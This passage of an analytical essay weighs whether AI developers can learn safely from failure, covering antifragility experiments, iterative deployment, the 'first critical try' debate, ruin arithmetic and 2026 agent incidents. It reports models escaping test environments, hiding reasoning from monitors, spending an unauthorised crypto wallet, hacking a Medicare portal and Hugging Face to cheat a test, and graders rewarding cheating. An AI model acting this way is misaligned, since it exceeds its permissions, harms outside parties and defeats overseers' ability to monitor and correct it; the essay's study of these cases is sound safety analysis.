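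The theorem adapts a more modest result by Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*. They showed that in some environment with three states and two steps, the policy that looks best differs from the one that is best. The difference need not be large. In one of their three-state, two-step examples, people pay 15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The expected loss is only 10, so the mistake costs 5 on average.

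The historical evidence in Jin and Lee is more persuasive than the theorem. Researchers have repeatedly found attacks that others had considered unlikely or impractical, such as tiny changes to an image that mislead a classifier, or backdoors planted in training data. This history is a good reason to expect more surprises, but much weaker evidence that one will be catastrophic, since most of those attacks did limited damage.

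Another problem is that the definition of antifragility does not mention shocks. In the example with gaps of 10, 8, 6 and 4, the system might have improved because its developers bought better data during four quiet years. It would still count as antifragile, even though there were no shocks for it to gain from. The average can also hide a recent setback. Gaps of 100, 20, 20 and 40 give average regrets of 100, 60, about 47 and 45, so the average still falls in the year when the gap doubles.

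Measuring the gap is hard too, because nobody knows the best policy for the true environment. Jin and Lee suggest estimating it with detailed simulations and with statistical methods that allow for rare feedback. But a simulation, like Taleb and Douady's test, can't be used to find a risk its designers left out. Jin and Lee accept that no method can avoid every such failure, and they say that designing methods that reliably shrink the gap is an open problem.

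The word "antifragile" therefore has three separate tests in this literature, and a system can pass any one of them while failing the others.

| Sense | Test | Example that passes only this test |
|---|---|---|
| Taleb | More variation raises the average outcome, over some range | An option, which gains from price swings but never learns |
| Hendrycks | Past failures make similar failures less likely | A firm that never repeats a mistake but meets new kinds of failure faster than it can learn |
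| Jin and Lee | Average regret falls over time | A model that improves every year on better data, without any shocks |

### A shared register of failures

Most of the paper's recommendations are sensible whether or not catastrophe is inevitable. Jin and Lee want developers to test systems repeatedly, invite outsiders to attack them, and track performance across versions instead of reporting a single pass or fail. They treat the claim "We passed *the* robustness test!" as a warning sign. Benchmarks should include new attacks as people discover them. Dangerous tests should be run in simulations or on isolated copies, and updates should go to a small group of users first.

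Jin and Lee also propose an AI version of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number. Laboratories could then protect themselves by learning from one another's failures, much as new restaurants learn from the ones that closed. Publishing a flaw can also help attackers, so they recommend the usual practice in computer security, in which the finder tells the affected companies privately, gives them a short time to fix the problem, and then publishes it. Where the details are confidential, an organisation could publish only the type of attack. A bank, for example, could describe how an intruder forged access credentials without releasing any transaction records.

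Such a register would probably be harder to run for AI than for ordinary software. A software flaw usually sits in particular lines of code that a programmer can correct. A jailbreak may work on several models for reasons nobody fully understands, and a fix that stops one wording may miss another. Entries would need to record which models resist an attack, and developers would have to repeat the attack on each new version. Jin and Lee call for systematic re-checking.

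### What the experiments have measured

Several researchers have tried to build or detect antifragile AI, and their results depend heavily on what they compare the system with. *Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath, 2018) describes an early attempt, a planning program for a wheeled robot. When an oil spill throws the robot off its path across a five-by-six grid, the program unlocks small moves and turns that get the robot out and help it with later spills. But the designers had supplied those actions in advance and hidden them. The paper's definition of antifragility is also very broad, because it requires only that a system eventually become robust or resilient to a hazard if it is fragile to it, so a system that was robust from the start qualifies automatically.

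In *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023) trained four types of image-classifying neural network on three sets of images, with three random starting points for each combination. They then set more and more of each network's parameters to zero, in 25 steps, and measured its accuracy on normal images and on images altered to mislead it. The alterations were strong enough to halve the intact network's accuracy.

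In this study, the baseline is a network whose accuracy falls in proportion to the share of parameters removed. If a network loses 40% of the parameters in a layer and keeps 80% of its accuracy, it beats the baseline of 60%, so the method classifies the layer as antifragile even though the network has become worse. Removing parameters occasionally improved accuracy, but a layer can earn the label without any improvement. Often the label means only that the layer has parameters to spare.

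The scores did prove useful. When Pravin and colleagues retrained networks but left the fragile layers unchanged, the networks resisted attack better than normally trained ones. The improvement was larger for the two sets of photographs than for handwritten digits. However, the researchers used the attacks to decide which layers to train, and the networks trained only on unaltered images, so they never learned from the attacks.

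A recent test of language models has a similar problem with its label. De la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026), in *When Stress Becomes Signal*, gave banking-risk questions to five systems, one with a single AI agent and four that combined several. They wrote 50 clean questions and made ten harder versions of each, with contradictory claims, excess detail, ambiguous references or out-of-date figures. An automatic judge scored the answers. Average quality fell by 31.8% for the single agent and by 35.4% for a system in which one agent combined the answers of independent analysts. The declines for the other three were in between. All five systems still received the label "antifragility-compatible".

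The method assigns the label by estimating from the judge's scores how much stress each answer seems to reflect, then checking whether these estimates vary more than the stress the researchers actually applied. De la Chica and colleagues interpret the extra variation as structure that a later system could learn from, but it might only mean that the agents are very sensitive to bad input. They say that their method measures and does not learn, and they report no test of whether any system could improve by using the extra variation.

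The most informative experiment, in *Antifragile perimeter control* (Sun, Makridis and colleagues, 2024), simulated a city where a controller limits how many cars cross between the centre and the surrounding area. The controller uses reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting itself according to a numerical reward. The researchers also gave it data on how fast the number of cars was changing, and a reward for keeping some road capacity spare.

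The controller trained on 50 simulated periods of normal traffic, then on 25 with steadily worse disruption. The researchers tested it on each new level of disruption before training it on that level. At the worst level of extra demand, cars spent an average of 27.6% less time on the roads over 25 runs than with a standard learning controller. When the disruption reduced road capacity instead, they spent up to 41.9% less.

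This controller is less fragile than the others tested, but it is not antifragile even by the study's own measure, skewness. Skewness is positive when a few very bad results stretch one end of the distribution. Sun and colleagues count positive skewness as fragile and negative skewness as antifragile. For extra demand, their controller scored 0.43 and the standard one 0.84. They acknowledge that full antifragility may be unattainable on roads, since a large enough disruption will slow any network. The measure also becomes misleading in gridlock. Once traffic has stopped, each extra car adds about the same delay, so skewness falls back towards zero and the network appears less fragile. The researchers say their method is unsuitable for such catastrophes.

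Tests of different learning rates, which set how much the controller changes after each experience, give some idea of what learning contributed. At a quarter of the chosen rate, total time on the roads at peak demand more than doubled, although slower learning may also have left the controller less well trained before the disruptions began. At four times the chosen rate, the controller did about 4% better when training worked, but training sometimes broke down completely. A direct test of learning from failure would expose only one of two copies of the controller to disruption, then compare both on the same new disruption.

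### Who does the learning?

Some AI systems have had trouble using even a plain report of failure. *Hell or High Water* (2025) tested language models on tasks in which a software tool could stop working. The models received an explicit message that the tool was unavailable and that they should try another, but they could not reliably find a backup plan. Among models with publicly available weights, those with 70 billion parameters did far better than smaller ones, and newer models are probably better still. But a model that finds a backup plan has only recovered from the failure, and it will be no better for the next user unless the lesson is stored.

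A failure can lead to changes in different parts of an AI system. Tay and the traffic controller changed while they were running. In Reflexion, a method that Jin and Lee discuss, a language model generates a reflection on a failed attempt and uses it in the next one, while its parameters stay fixed. Developers can also update a separate filter that blocks harmful answers, or retrain the model on its failures and release a new version. In these last two cases, the company has learned from the failure, but the model that failed has not improved by itself.

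Jin and Lee want more of this learning to be automatic. They complain that when a system is retrained between versions, new problems can keep appearing as old ones are fixed, and that human testers limit how quickly it can adapt. Their formal definition doesn't require automatic learning, however. It tracks the beliefs of a whole community, so a system can qualify as antifragile even if people do all the learning.

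There are good safety reasons to leave people in charge of that step. Retraining is slow, which is a real drawback when attackers need only days to find a new jailbreak, but it gives developers a fixed version to test before release. If a model keeps changing in use, earlier test results no longer describe the current version. As a compromise, a system could collect failures and propose changes automatically, while people test each change before it reaches users. Testing is especially important because one update can spread a mistake to every copy of a model at once.

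## Can AI companies and governments learn from failure if one failure could be final?

The best-known attempt to learn from failure in AI is iterative deployment, in which a company releases its systems in steps and uses what goes wrong with each one to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, says the company once expected artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any mental task a person can) to arrive in a single jump. In that case, the only way to practise is to treat weak systems with more caution than they deserve, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and expects to learn something from each one about the next. Releasing systems also lets it see how people misuse them in practice, and gives society time to adapt.

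OpenAI qualifies its statement by calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones and accepting that some failures could be irrecoverable. If a future model is too risky for a normal release, the company may restrict it to trusted users or release only its outputs. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the statement favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, so Brundage's complaint is about who would bear the burden of proof when the danger is uncertain.

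OpenAI's best example of the method came a year later in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. A limited group of staff used the model under monitoring, and it did things that the company's tests had not caught. In one case, OpenAI told the model to report its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when faced with such restrictions.

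OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and everything they missed was low severity. This is antifragility in Hendrycks's sense, with people doing most of the learning. But the replay covered kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds.

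### One critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that developers can keep learning this way up to the most dangerous systems. He argued in 2022 that they must get alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want) right on the first critical try, meaning the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. He thinks researchers would eventually solve the problem if they had unlimited retries. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but some problems may appear only above a certain level of ability, and others may return after an early fix seemed to remove them. For example, a system too weak to deceive its makers gives them little practice at catching one that can. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same objection central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

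Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that there will be a first critical try but argues that researchers can learn from failures before it. They can build small-scale versions of the failures they fear, including models that behave well only to deceive their trainers. Christiano also expects AI to improve gradually, with training continuing along the way, so the step from the last harmless system to the first dangerous one may not be large. He thinks AI will be useful for alignment research before it can overpower anyone.

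Christiano conceded, though, that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder for scientists.

Events in 2026 support both Christiano and Yudkowsky to some extent. The failures of OpenAI's long-running model were survivable and gave early warning of a more serious problem, as Christiano would expect. But tests designed for earlier models had missed them, which is what worries Yudkowsky. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported from more than two dozen sources that both companies have unreleased models that are difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hide their reasoning or give a cover story to the people monitoring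 them. If so, researchers may learn less from each failure just as failures become more dangerous.

### The arithmetic of ruin

Yudkowsky's objection describes what mathematicians and insurers call a ruin problem. Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses everything and can't place another bet. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argued that it calls for different rules from ordinary risk. If each round carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n rounds is

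(1 − p)ⁿ

If each round carries the same independent probability p of a final failure, the probability of surviving n rounds is (1 − p)^n, which approaches zero as n grows, however small p is. The risk may seem reasonable in every round when each is considered separately.

Learning changes the result if it reduces p, the risk per round. Suppose p starts at 1%. It could stay there, fall by a tenth each round as developers learn, or rise by a tenth each round because each new system is more powerful.

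| Risk per round | Chance of surviving 20 rounds | Chance of surviving 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 82% | 37% |
| Falls by a tenth each round | 92% | 90% |
| Rises by a tenth each round | 56% | 0% |

If the risk of ruin starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each round, the chance of surviving an unlimited number of rounds is about 90%, because the risks (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on) add up to only 10%. More than half of that total comes in the first seven rounds, before most of the learning has happened. Learning can make survival much more likely, but it cannot undo ruin in an early round.

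Ruin can be certain eventually even if the risk keeps falling toward zero. If the risk is 1% in the first round, half of that in the second, a third of that 1% in the third and so on, the risks add up without limit and ruin is certain eventually. A developer whose errors shrank this way would still count as antifragile under Jin and Lee's definition. But the chance of surviving a million rounds would be about 87%, so the risk over the next few rounds can matter much more than the long-run outcome.

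Averages can also hide the danger. Suppose 1,000 gamblers each make the same bet 100 times, with a 99% chance of gaining 2% and a 1% chance of losing everything. Their average final wealth should be about 2.65 times what they started with, but about 634 of them will be ruined, while the other 366 will have more than seven times their starting wealth. This process is non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many players differs from what one player experiences over time. The restaurant trade can rely on the average over many players because it survives when individual restaurants close, but humanity can't because it is a single player.

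### Does the precautionary principle apply to AI?

Taleb and colleagues conclude that learning from experience can't be the main defence against ruin, because the decisive evidence comes only when the disaster happens. They propose a precautionary principle for such cases. If an action is suspected of risking severe harm to the whole public, the people proposing it must show with near-certainty that it is safe. Brundage thought OpenAI was adopting the opposite burden of proof.

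Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle only to harm that can spread, is irreversible and could be global. In their paper, they consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited and well understood, but they think genetically modified crops could cause harm worldwide and call for severe limits on them.

Most uses of AI would not meet these conditions. If a shop's chatbot misstates the refund policy, only a few customers are harmed and the shop can correct the mistake. But when an AI agent can act on other people's computers, its mistakes can spread. Some mistakes are also hard to reverse. A company can't recall a model once outsiders have downloaded its weights, the numbers that define it. OpenAI's misplaced post is a harmless example of the same problem. The company quickly closed it, but other people had already copied the method, and a model made by Anthropic later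 used it too.

Whether the harm could be global is much more controversial. No known incident has come close, and anyone who doubts that AI could overpower humanity will think no system meets this condition. But Taleb and colleagues do not require a past example, only connections through which harm could spread everywhere, and they think scientists can often judge whether these exist without knowing exactly what would go wrong. By that standard, the principle plausibly covers training and running the most capable agents, though not most products built with AI.

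Critics object that the principle could forbid almost anything. Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an infinite loss, so any real probability of it outweighs every finite benefit. But deciding not to build AI could also contribute to a global disaster, for example if AI would have helped stop an engineered virus. With infinite losses possible on both sides, the calculation can't favour either choice. Taleb and colleagues reply that they limit the principle to genuine risks of global ruin, and that some risks are practically zero because the earth has survived comparable natural events for three billion years. This reply works for everyday risks, but advanced AI and engineered viruses have no such record. A better defence is to treat ruin as a very large but finite loss, which still justifies demanding strong evidence of safety and lets governments compare the risk of going ahead with the risk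 of waiting.

Governments would also need other countries to follow the same rule. Yudkowsky argues that if only the leading developers hold back, others will be able to build equally dangerous systems a few years later.

### Could safety measures make the final failure worse?

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argued in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that some safety measures could increase the danger by postponing failure. They assume that AI will fail at some point, that more powerful AI will do more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let developers build more powerful AI before that happens. On these assumptions, an earlier failure would do less harm, just as a climber who is certain to fall is better off falling near the ground.

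Suppose that harm is proportional to power, and that a safety measure delays failure until power reaches 100 instead of 10. The measure then makes the harm ten times worse, so it would be worthwhile only if it also had a more than 90% chance of preventing failure altogether.

One reply is that failure may not be inevitable. Another is that safety measures can reduce the harm from a failure as well as delay it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne think both replies face serious difficulties, partly because no safeguard is perfect. The second reply seems stronger, but it works better for some measures than for others. Cutting off a training environment from the internet limits the damage a model can do even if its goals are wrong, while training a model to behave well in tests may mainly lead people to trust it more and give it wider access. The argument is therefore a good reason to prefer safeguards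 that limit damage over ones that only make failures rarer. It does little to justify letting early failures happen, unless someone notices them and learns from them.

### Did anyone notice the failures of 2026?

OpenAI often noticed failures late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one June case, which OpenAI found in September, a model under test came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. The model questioned whether it had permission to use the money, decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and made a payment.

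The best-documented delay followed a breach of a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent hacked into the portal to get data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and texts that the Australian government released in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
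|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

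OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had viewed patient records. But when it published its account of successful learning on 20 July, it had apparently not noticed the breach, which was already a month old.

In another case, outside researchers discovered roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had been almost inactive for a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. Less than two weeks later, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for investigating and disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports.

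The published cases are a small selection. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. This number is less alarming given that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, some of them designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it could not finish the task otherwise. At that rate, 200,000 such runs would produce 3,000 attempts. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Still, to judge whether similar failures are becoming less likely, an outsider would need to know the number of failures, the number of runs and the conditions of those runs.

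Training can also teach a model the wrong lesson from a failure. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to do better on a cybersecurity test. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that automated graders had rewarded cheating in earlier training. When a grader misses a successful cheat, it gives the model full marks, and this failure of oversight makes the model more likely to cheat again.

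OpenAI eventually blocked models from using the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. It also paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. These changes limit the damage from the next failure even if nobody has predicted what form it will take.

### Which rules help people learn, and which limit the damage?

Incident reporting mainly helps people learn. After the Medicare breach, Australia announced a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Such a rule could have removed most of the 29 days between when OpenAI recorded the breach and when it sent its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days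 before that, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. The planned standards would also require security controls throughout development, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Those controls matter because the agent that breached the portal was an internal one.

A government review also suggested making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. This would give developers more skin in the game, but a company that fears prosecution may look less hard for its own failures. Punishing late reports more severely than prompt ones would probably reduce that problem. Reports also have to describe the failure, not just confirm that one happened, if others are to learn from them, as in the shared register that Jin and Lee propose.

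Regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a system under official supervision, can produce lessons while limiting damage, but only if the system can't act outside the trial. OpenAI's agents repeatedly got out of test environments in 2026. Scheduled reviews let governments correct rules that have become too weak or too strict, but a review every few years is slow for systems that change within months. An incident or a large jump in capability should probably trigger an earlier review.

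Mills describes a debate among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or to stop training new ones. Internal use would make it harder for outsiders to misuse the models, but it would give up some of the learning that OpenAI expects from release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use would not have prevented the Medicare breach or the Hugging Face hack, since unreleased models were responsible for both.

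In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend a policy of resilience. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and are sceptical of drastic measures against a sudden takeover. They want governments to gather evidence about how AI is used and how it fails, and to strengthen defences that would help whatever AI turns out to do. They also oppose policies that keep AI in a few hands, because these create single points of failure.

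This is good advice for harms that society can absorb, and it resembles Taleb's case for replacing one large bank with ten small ones. But the analogy does not hold if a single failure could be final. If ten AI developers each have an independent 1% risk of causing ruin in a given round, the combined risk is about 9.6%, and having nine other developers does not reduce the damage if one causes ruin.
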